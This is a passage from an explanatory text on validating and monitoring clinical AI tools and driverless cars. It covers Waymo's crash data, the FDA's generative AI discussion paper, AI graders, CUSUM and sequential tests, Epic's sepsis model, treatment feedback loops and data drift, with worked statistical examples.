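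The estimate depends on the assumption that both hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This assumption often fails because early adopters tend to differ from other hospitals. They may have more staff, or a head of radiology who is reorganising the whole department at the same time. A comparison between sites can reveal a large failure or benefit, but it is weak evidence for a small one.

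In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of 3/*n*, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires roughly 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

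Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has covered a similar distance, mostly by carrying passengers. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

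The significance of the 82 percent figure depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo knows about nearly every bump its cars suffer, but people often do not report minor crashes to the police. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo took the human rate from police records in the cities where the company operated and raised it to allow for unreported injury crashes. Even if a correction like this had wrongly raised the human count by half, removing it would only reduce the advantage from 82 to 73 percent.

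The choice of human driver for the comparison matters more for what the result means. The average human rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and it is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know how injuries would change if driverless taxis replaced ordinary traffic. A passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober professional driver needs a comparison with such drivers, and Waymo's advantage over them would probably be smaller. The kind of road also matters, because an average over all of Waymo's miles provides little evidence about rare conditions such as freeway lane closures. The company paused freeway rides in November 2026 after trouble in one such closure.

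It remains uncertain whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a real halving of the rate would be hard to distinguish from luck. The evidence for fewer injuries is much stronger, but Waymo could collect it only by putting its cars among the public before anyone knew whether they were safer.

### Randomised rollout

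If a health service can't give a system to every clinic at once, it can choose at random which clinics go first. The clinics still waiting serve as a control group, and because the order is random, they don't differ systematically from the early ones. Randomising the order adds little burden when the rollout would take months anyway. It can reveal effects that other designs can't separate from background differences, including harm from how staff use a system that is accurate by itself. The MASAI trial randomised individual women within a running screening programme.

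If a hospital randomised single scans in the X-ray example, each flagged scan that moved forward would push others back. Scans in the control group would then wait longer than they would have without the tool, so the trial would exaggerate the tool's benefit. Randomising whole days or whole hospitals avoids this but provides less independent information. For example, fifty visits to one doctor resemble each other more than fifty visits to fifty doctors. If the correlation between two visits to the same doctor is only 0.02, fifty visits carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, because the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02.

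*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom and colleagues at Penda Health and OpenAI, shows how much researchers can measure in a running service. Penda is a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, used an OpenAI model to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. It displayed a warning when it found a likely mistake and left the decision to the clinician. The study compared clinicians with and without access to the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then rated a random sample of the visits for errors.

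Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. About one diagnostic error was avoided for every 18 visits. The study tested the tool as working clinicians used it with real patients, so it comes much closer to validation than a test on written cases would. The results also depended on how Penda's clinics introduced the tool. They adjusted it to fit the visit and actively encouraged clinicians to respond to its warnings, so a clinic that only switches it on should expect a smaller benefit.

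Errors in the notes are only a proxy for harm to patients. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups, possibly because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. If so, a study would need many more patients to detect a benefit. The physicians rated visits from the written record, so the tool could also have improved the ratings by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes, without improving the care. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, which is a reason to repeat it independently. The health organisation PATH has since begun a randomised trial of the tool that follows patients' outcomes.

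### The FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA has started to consider which of these designs it might accept for generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

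The FDA took its approach from the way medicine trains and licenses doctors. No examiner tests a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet, and nobody can test a chatbot on every possible question. A manufacturer would first put the device through benchmarks, which are reusable tests of knowledge, safety behaviour and consistency. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The test would apply to the finished device as users receive it, so a high score for the underlying language model would not be enough. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares device submissions, lists five forms of this clinical confirmation in order of rigour and exposure of patients:

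1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on real patient inputs from the past. Synthetic cases may supplement them where data are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment runs it on live cases and hides the output from those giving care.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors who play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, with or without knowing its source.
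5. A prospective study follows new patients and may randomise them.

The actors let the developer test the parts of a conversation that shadow deployment cannot. An actor can answer the device's questions, mention chest pain only when asked, and repeat the same story to several versions of the device. This shows the developer whether the device asks the right follow-up question, but not how often real patients describe their symptoms in ways the scriptwriters did not imagine.

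A device would not have to pass through all five. The FDA would demand more evidence for devices that act more independently and for those whose wrong answers have more serious consequences. Recommending hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low on both scales, while telling a patient how to adjust an insulin dose ranks high, even if the device only provides information and adds "talk to your doctor." Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not specify how much evidence each combination would require. A manufacturer therefore cannot work out whether its product needs a shadow deployment or a trial.

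Open-ended answers also need a standard, because different replies to a patient can all be good. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the agency suggests comparing a device either with a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or with "a median clinician in practice". A device can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose a median clinician agrees with the panel in 80 percent of cases and the device agrees in 85 percent. The device does better than the median clinician but still departs from the panel's consensus in 15 percent of cases. The fair comparison depends on who would otherwise have treated the patient. For someone with no access to a doctor, even the median clinician may be too demanding a standard.

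In the comment *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert at a law firm, observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz's more important objection is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design inputs for a device whose outputs vary, even though manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria from those inputs. Without clear criteria, even a large, well-run study has nothing definite to pass or fail. The agency also concedes that some of these studies may be too small for conventional measures of effectiveness, and it asks the public how to set sample sizes. The X-ray calculation gives a starting point for a single yes-or-no output, but a conversation can go wrong in many ways, and each one that matters needs its own sample size.

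### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The most important question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before marketing if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the forms of monitoring under consideration: periodically repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. The agency also asks about re-testing after changes.

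Innolitics has proposed the trade to the FDA since 2024. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, and that a small company has to pay for the study before earning anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics therefore expects the trade to save manufacturers time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. The firm sells help with these submissions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the table of harm-free uses supports part of its case, because no affordable study before release will rule out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

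That argument does not apply to common failures. Testing on as few as 300 cases will usually expose a fault that occurs once in a hundred, and the cases can be old records or actors' performances, so no patient has to depend on the device yet. Leaving such faults for monitoring to find would put patients at risk without adding any knowledge. The argument is therefore strongest for rare harms and effects that appear only in real use, and weak for faults that a replay or a shadow deployment could have found within weeks.

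Using deployment as the trial also raises a problem of consent. People who join a trial normally learn that the device is unproven and can refuse. A patient whose clinic has bought an authorised device will usually assume that someone has already shown that it works, and may not know that software was involved. If regulators authorise devices while evidence is still being collected, patients take on some of the risk of a trial without being asked. A notice in the clinic would help a little, though it gives no real choice to a patient with only one clinic nearby. Delay also harms patients if a device works and they go without it for two years. Their interests deserve weight, but nobody can measure that harm until there is evidence that the device works.

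Incentives also change at release. Before authorisation, a manufacturer cannot sell its product without evidence, so it has a strong reason to finish the study. Afterwards, sales continue whether or not monitoring produces any evidence, and unfavourable findings cost the manufacturer money. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring and considered current standards too loose. She holds vendors responsible for keeping their products working, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

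Hospitals cannot easily take over the task. In response to an earlier FDA request, the American Hospital Association warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems, according to 24x7. Failures could then go unnoticed longest in the places with the fewest doctors to correct them. Provider groups have asked the FDA to make manufacturers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

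Manufacturers have resisted part of that burden. When the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use, patients called for stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. Industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements. But requiring less evidence before release makes sense only if monitoring afterwards is compulsory. If companies get the lighter requirements without compulsory monitoring, there will be less evidence overall.

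A wide range of groups had commented to the FDA by the time comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. The Chamber of Commerce asked for evaluation by specific clinical task instead of broad claims of "competency". It also asked for requirements that rise gradually with risk, so that a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a device does not greatly increase the burden. It wants the agency to count advice that sends patients to hospital unnecessarily as well as advice that fails to send those who should go.

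In early November the FDA was still planning to develop a policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington expects this could take months or years, since the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance documents only years later. There is some reason to doubt that the trade will go far. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

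The TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot already comes close to the trade. It exempts companies from authorisation before marketing while they collect data from real use, as MedTech Dive explained in September. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. The FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device at that point, so these companies are gathering evidence for a kind of product with almost no regulatory history. How much the FDA learns will depend on whether they have a comparison group. People often seek therapy when they feel at their worst, and many improve over the following weeks without treatment. If a company reports only that its users felt better after two months, the FDA will not be able to tell how much the voice agent contributed. Randomly assigning some callers to start a few weeks later would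 provide a comparison, provided that anyone in urgent need gets help at once.

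## Measuring performance on live cases

After release, the owner of a system needs to know whether it still works as well as it did in the study that justified its use. This requires comparing its outputs with ground truth and deciding whether a run of errors is due to chance or a real decline. Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning without ground truth, but they do not measure accuracy. A trial protocol obliges researchers to find the correct answers, but nobody has that duty in routine care unless the hospital or the manufacturer assigns it.

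### Where the correct answers come from

Later outcomes take the least work to collect, because hospitals record many of them anyway. How long they take to become available depends on the condition. A hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but a screening programme waits about two years to count the cancers it missed. A faulty system keeps running in the meantime. If the hospital with the X-ray tool had to wait 30 days for each answer, the tool would process another 6,000 scans before the hospital saw the first evidence of a fault.

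Live cases, like the archived records used for replay, are missing some outcomes. If the tool and the radiologist both miss an urgent finding, the patient may go to a different hospital when the symptoms get worse, and the first hospital then counts the case as a correct negative.

Expert review can supply an answer within a day, but it takes staff time. At three minutes a scan, a second radiologist needs ten hours to reread a day's 200 scans and one hour to reread a random 20. Using the first radiologist's report takes no extra time, but the report is not fully independent of the tool, because the radiologist may have hurried through the scans the tool didn't flag.

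Reviewers should not see the system's output. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged 50 AI answers without knowing which model had written them or how AI graders had scored them. Even blinded experts disagree, which limits what their review can measure. If two radiologists disagree on 5 percent of scans, one reading per scan cannot establish that a tool's error rate is 1 percent. A hospital needs a third reader or a later outcome to settle the disputed scans.

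### The misses among unflagged cases

A busy hospital will be tempted to check only the flagged scans. There are 28 of them a day, and they need attention anyway. But checking them reveals almost nothing about a fall in sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Flags a day | Correct flags | Unflagged scans | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 28 | 9 (32%) | 172 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 27 | 8 (30%) | 173 | 2 |

The number of misses doubles, but the share of correct flags drops by only two percentage points. If the hospital calculated sensitivity from the flagged scans alone, it would get 100 percent, because the tool would have caught every positive case the hospital knew about. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises whenever a test result determines who gets the definitive check.

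The hospital therefore has to review some unflagged scans too. A random sample of these contains one miss per 172 scans, so a radiologist who reviews 20 a day finds a miss about every nine days.

Reviewing the more doubtful scans at a higher rate is more efficient. Suppose the 20 unflagged scans with the highest scores contain 70 percent of the misses. A radiologist who reviewed half of these and one in twenty of the other 152 would read about 18 scans a day and find a miss roughly every three days. To keep the estimate unbiased, the hospital counts each miss from the high-scoring group as two and each miss from the rest as twenty. However, a single miss found among the low-scoring scans then moves the estimate a lot.

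A count of misses also needs to be divided by the number of reviews. If the hospital doubles its reviews, it will find about twice as many misses even though the tool has not changed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in driverless cars. American companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, but the crash data do not include miles driven. A company with a large fleet can therefore report more crashes than a small competitor and still have safer cars. Such reports are useful for finding faults but are a poor basis for ranking companies.

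### AI models as graders

Checking a flag on a scan takes minutes, but checking a discharge letter means reading the patient's record. A hospital that produces 1,000 letters a week cannot spare doctors to check them all. A second AI model can grade every letter cheaply, much as OpenAI uses a model to grade replayed conversations, but the hospital then has to find out how often the grader is wrong.

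*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared AI graders with experts. Agreement ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83 percent, but these figures can overstate how well a grader performs. If experts accept 83 of 100 answers, a grader that accepts everything also agrees with them 83 percent of the time. That grader would score zero on Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Agreement also depends on which experts the grader is compared with. One grader in the review agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51 percent.

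Leniency is the most worrying grading error in monitoring because it hides failures. All four graders in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* accepted more answers than the stricter of the two clinicians did. Using several graders does not solve this, since they can all miss the same failures. Graders can also be reliable on some criteria and unreliable on others. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It advises checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, so a hospital might trust a grader to spot a missing drug but not to judge whether the follow-up plan is sensible.

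Some results support using models as graders. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models matched the scores of expert panels more closely than a second set of human panels did, although the second panels scored only 30 cases. Training a model for grading also seems to help. *ClinConsensus* (2026) tested graders against 82,500 decisions from each of two groups of physicians, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" decisions. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76, and a much smaller model trained for the task averaged 0.83.

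A hospital can correct for a grader's errors if doctors check some of the same letters. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the grader like a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of good letters that it passes, and its specificity *q*₀ is the share of bad letters that it fails. If the true share of good letters is *θ*, the grader will pass a share

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

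which rearranges to

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

For example, the grader passes 900 of 1,000 letters, so *p* is 0.90. Doctors check a random 250 of them and find 215 good and 35 bad. The grader passed 211 of the good letters, which makes *q*₁ about 0.98, and failed 21 of the bad ones, which makes *q*₀ 0.60. The corrected share of good letters is 0.50 ÷ 0.58, or 86 percent. About 14 percent of the letters are therefore bad, although the grader failed only 10 percent.

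This estimate is still rough because the specificity comes from only 35 bad letters. With that uncertainty alone, the share of bad letters could be from 11 to 19 percent. The doctors' 250 checks would give a range of 10 to 18 percent without the grader, so the grader adds little in the first week. It becomes useful in later weeks, when the hospital can apply the same correction to thousands of new letters. If the pass rate then falls from 90 to 85 percent, the corrected share of bad letters rises from 14 to 22 percent.

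The correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same. A new version of the letter-writing assistant might make a kind of mistake that the grader always misses, and the pass rate would not change. Doctors therefore need to keep checking a few new letters every week, and more after an update.

### Distinguishing a decline from bad luck

A hospital that monitors sensitivity by running an ordinary significance test on each week's cases is likely to get a false alarm within a year, even if nothing is wrong. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so over 52 independent weeks the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. If the hospital instead retests all the data since launch each week, the tests overlap and false alarms accumulate more slowly, but one is still certain eventually if testing continues indefinitely. Staff who have investigated several false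 alarms may well ignore a real alarm.

The cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed for continuous checking. The hospital first chooses an acceptable sensitivity, such as 0.90, and a lower one that it wants to detect, such as 0.80. It then keeps a running score *S*, which starts at zero and changes with each confirmed positive case:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *wₜ*)

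The weight *w* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability at the lower sensitivity to its probability at the higher one. A miss has a probability of 0.20 at the lower sensitivity and 0.10 at the higher one, so it adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.69. A correct flag adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.12. One miss therefore cancels out about six correct flags, and the score tends to rise once more than about one positive in seven is a miss. Because the score cannot go below zero, a long period of good performance cannot push it so low that it hides a later decline. The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

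If sensitivity falls to 0.80, the score rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044 per positive case. At 0.90 it would drift down by 0.037 per case if it could go below zero. Standard approximations then give the average number of confirmed positives before an alarm:

- after a fall to 0.80, (*h* − 1 + e⁻ʰ) ÷ 0.044
- with no fall, (eʰ − *h* − 1) ÷ 0.037

| Threshold | Positives to detect the fall | Positives per false alarm | Detection time at 10 positives a day | Time per false alarm |
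|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 440 | 5 days | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 90 | 3,900 | 9 days | 13 months |
| 7 | 135 | 30,000 | 2 weeks | 8 years |

The approximations ignore how far the score jumps past the threshold, so the true numbers are somewhat higher. A threshold of 5 seems reasonable, since one false alarm a year is tolerable and a threshold of 3 would detect the decline only four days sooner. A smaller decline takes much longer to detect. If sensitivity falls only to 0.85, the same chart needs about 260 positives to detect the change.

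The last two columns are based on the hospital confirming every positive case, including the ones the tool missed, which means rereading all 200 scans a day. If it rereads a random 20, it confirms one positive a day. Better statistics can't make up for having so few confirmed cases, and the chart then takes three months to detect the fall to 0.80. By that time the tool has missed about 90 more urgent findings than it would have at its old sensitivity.

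A CUSUM chart also produces a false alarm eventually. Newer methods, called any-time-valid, instead limit the chance of ever having one, however often the hospital checks the data and whenever it stops. They can be understood as bets. The hospital starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that sensitivity has fallen below 0.90. Each miss doubles its money, and each correct flag multiplies it by 8/9. If sensitivity is 0.90, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it does reach £20, the hospital has good evidence that sensitivity is below 0.90.

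If sensitivity is 0.80 from the first day, the money reaches £20 after about 67 positives. But if the tool works well for 1,000 positives and then declines, the hospital has by then lost nearly all its money and needs around 900 more positives to reach £20. It can avoid this by starting a new bet each month and dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of a false alarm among the bets. With 60 monthly bets over five years, each bet must reach £1,200, which takes about 160 positives after a fall in sensitivity, plus the wait for the next bet to start. The chance of any false alarm in those five years is then at most 5 percent, whereas the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5 would have produced four or five false alarms.

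Hospitals with hundreds of AI tools would run many such tests at once. For this situation, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to related methods that control the share of alarms that are false.

### Epic's sepsis model and the choice of ground truth

These calculations assume that the confirmed positives are correct, but it is hard to decide what counts as a positive for some conditions, such as sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs.

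Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software, released its widely used sepsis model in 2018. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. They also found that the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis.

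Much of the gap came from the ground truth, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team identified sepsis by clinical criteria and excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh said Epic's definition had little clinical meaning, but did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

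The model also added little to the doctors' judgement. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the Michigan study, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across all the independent tests.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can tune on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site. With alert thresholds set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it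 flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the first version. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different sensitivity. The 60 percent also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the model had the blood count it needs. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42 percent. A hospital deciding how many nurses to assign to sepsis screening needs the lower figure, even if it may be unfair to judge the model on cases it had no chance to predict.

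The choice of definition still matters with the new version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions against three established definitions:

| Definition and its main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
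| Sepsis-3, clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A hospital that changed its definition halfway through the year could see an unchanged model's measured performance suddenly rise or fall. It should choose the definition before monitoring starts and recalculate earlier results if the definition later has to change.

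### When an alert changes the outcome

Another difficulty in the four-site study was that clinicians saw the alerts. The study's definition of sepsis required a body fluid culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, turning a doubtful case into a confirmed one and making the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that sepsis rates stayed near their historical levels and that the old model had already been sending alerts. Dutta and colleagues' silent run is somewhat reassuring, because the AUROC under the same definition was still 0.89 even though no clinician saw the scores.

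Alerts can also make a model look worse than it is, because treatment prevents some of the cases it correctly predicted. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a model flags 100, of whom 50 would develop sepsis if nobody acted. It misses another 10 among the rest. Its true sensitivity is therefore 50 out of 60, or 83 percent, and half its alerts are correct. Doctors treat 80 of the flagged patients early and prevent 30 cases of sepsis. The records then contain 20 cases among the flagged patients and 10 among the rest, so measured sensitivity is 67 percent and only 20 percent of alerts appear correct. Preventing more of the flagged cases would lower both figures further.

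*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) warns that a hospital could respond by changing or abandoning a model that is saving lives. Retraining on these records would be particularly harmful, because the new model would learn to rate patients like the 30 whom treatment protected as low risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* finds that few prognostic models for intensive care account for the treatment they trigger, and that a widely used reporting guideline does not require developers to do so.

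One remedy is to use the flagged patients whom doctors did not treat to estimate how many cases would have occurred without treatment. Of the 20 untreated patients in the example, 10 developed sepsis. If doctors treat 80 percent of flagged patients, each untreated patient represents five flagged patients, so the estimate is 5 × 10 = 50 cases. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) builds this weighting into CUSUM charts. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, where the treatment is an early follow-up appointment.

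The weighting requires that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded data have the same underlying risk. This often fails because a doctor can see that one patient looks much sicker than another with identical test results. The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind. As doctors come to trust an accurate model, they may treat everyone it flags, which leaves no untreated patients in that group to weight and can make such a model the hardest to monitor.

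Feng and colleagues tested several charts on simulated data. The chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a decline that affected all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered its figures, but it could be among the slowest when the decline affected only some. The best results came from comparing predicted risks with actual outcomes, given the treatment each patient received, and looking for groups in which the predictions were too extreme. This method needs no weights, but it needs a model that predicts the risk with and without treatment. It still assumes that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the doctors.

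Ansari and colleagues instead add back the cases that treatment prevented. In the example, early treatment lowers the risk of the 80 treated patients by an average of 37.5 percentage points, which prevents 30 cases. Adding these to the 20 observed cases again gives 50. To use this method, the hospital needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, from a trial or a careful analysis of past patients. The method recovered the correct figures in simulations. It applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or visit. Epic's model updates its score every 15 minutes, so a hospital would first have to reduce each stay to a single prediction.

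Randomisation avoids most of these assumptions. Feng and colleagues consider randomising treatment, with the odds favouring the option the model recommends. That could be acceptable for follow-up appointments if a clinic has too few for everyone, but no doctor could randomise antibiotics for suspected sepsis. In their simulations, randomising sped up detection only in some cases, mainly when performance declined among patients who got the follow-up appointment, which was the less common choice in ordinary practice.

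A hospital could instead withhold a random share of the alerts and leave doctors free to treat anyone they are worried about. This shows how patients fare without the model, but withholding alerts can harm them. Estimating the share of correct alerts to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 withheld alerts. In the example, 100 alerts prevent 30 cases of sepsis, so withholding 96 would result in about 29 preventable cases. Ansari and colleagues raise this ethical objection for any model that has become part of standard care.

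Withholding alerts is much easier to defend before anyone knows whether they help, so the best time to do it is during the first rollout. Later, the hospital could withhold them only from patients just above the alert threshold, who have the least to lose, although the result would apply only to those patients. It could also compare patients admitted while the alert system was down for maintenance with similar patients admitted the week before. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but it doesn't require anyone to withhold useful alerts deliberately.

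### How much monitoring takes place

Dolin and colleagues, at Arizona State University, argue that monitoring of clinical AI is mostly manual, sporadic and reactive. They propose that hospitals treat it as formal hypothesis testing, with error rates fixed in advance. The hospital would first check whether the data have changed. If they have, it would test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount *τ*:

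*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

Here *M*₀ is performance before deployment and *M*₁ is performance now. If the X-ray tool had a sensitivity of 0.90 and *τ* is 0.05, the hospital acts only on evidence that sensitivity is below 0.85. The tolerance *τ* is useful because with enough data even a trivial decline becomes statistically significant. Setting it in advance also stops a manufacturer from deciding after a bad result that the decline was acceptable. But testing performance only after detecting a change in the data seems risky, since the test for data changes can miss one that matters. A hospital with confirmed cases should also test performance directly.

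Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is getting ground truth. Every test of performance needs it, and it is slow and expensive to get. Their framework also covers only predictive models, so it offers little help with an assistant that writes letters or answers questions.

Few AI health tools appear to be monitored after release. In a 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, Muralidharan and colleagues read the FDA's public documents on 692 AI devices and found a prospective study for surveillance after release in only 62 of them, or 9 percent. This figure leaves out any plans the public documents don't mention and any monitoring that hospitals do on their own, and a planned study may never produce results. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) similarly concludes that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and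 that such work rarely has funding.

Sharing the monitoring between hospitals would reduce the work for each one. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists a research project on federated evaluation, in which several sites test the same model on their own patients. Wong and colleagues used a similar method, with each health system analysing its own data and sharing only the results. If ten hospitals with the X-ray tool each confirm one positive a day, together they can detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 in nine days instead of three months. This works for a fault that affects all ten, such as a bad software update. If a new scanner causes the same fall at only one hospital, the pooled sensitivity drops only to 0.89, so each hospital still needs its own chart.

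## Detecting change without knowing the right answers

Confirming the right answer for a live case takes expert time or a long wait, but a system's inputs and outputs are available immediately. A hospital can compare this week's scans and scores with those from the validation study. This comparison, called drift detection, is fast and takes little effort, but it can find differences that don't reduce the system's accuracy and miss real drops in accuracy.

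### How the data can change

Suppose the hospital with the X-ray tool buys a new scanner that produces darker images. The patients are the same, but the inputs have changed, which is called input shift or covariate shift. In its pure form, the mix of images changes while the chance that a patient with a given image has the finding stays the same. The tool may still get worse, because it never learned from images this dark. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that scanner changes affected the accuracy of chest X-ray classifiers more than changes in patient demographics did.

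Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in the share of patients who are ill. If another hospital takes over most of the emergency cases, the share of scans with the urgent finding might fall from 5 to 1 percent. Of 200 scans a day, 2 would then show the finding instead of 10. With sensitivity and specificity still at 0.90, the tool flags on average 1.8 of these 2 scans and 19.8 of the other 198. Its positive predictive value drops from 32 to 8 percent, although the tool reads each scan as well as before. Radiologists who find that only one flag in twelve is right may well stop hurrying to the flagged scans.

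Concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to correct answers. Suppose a new guideline also counts a milder form of the finding as urgent, which raises the number of urgent scans from 10 to 20 a day. If the tool flags the milder cases no more often than healthy scans, it catches 1 of the 10 added cases, and its sensitivity falls from 90 percent (9 of 10) to 50 percent (10 of 20). The scans, the scores and the 28 daily flags do not change, so comparing old and new data could not reveal the shift.

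### Comparing old data with new

The hospital first chooses a reference window, such as the scans from the validation study, and a live window, such as the latest day or month. Using the previous month as the reference would hide a slow change, because the reference would drift with the live data. A comparison of January with July may detect only that pneumonia is more common in winter.

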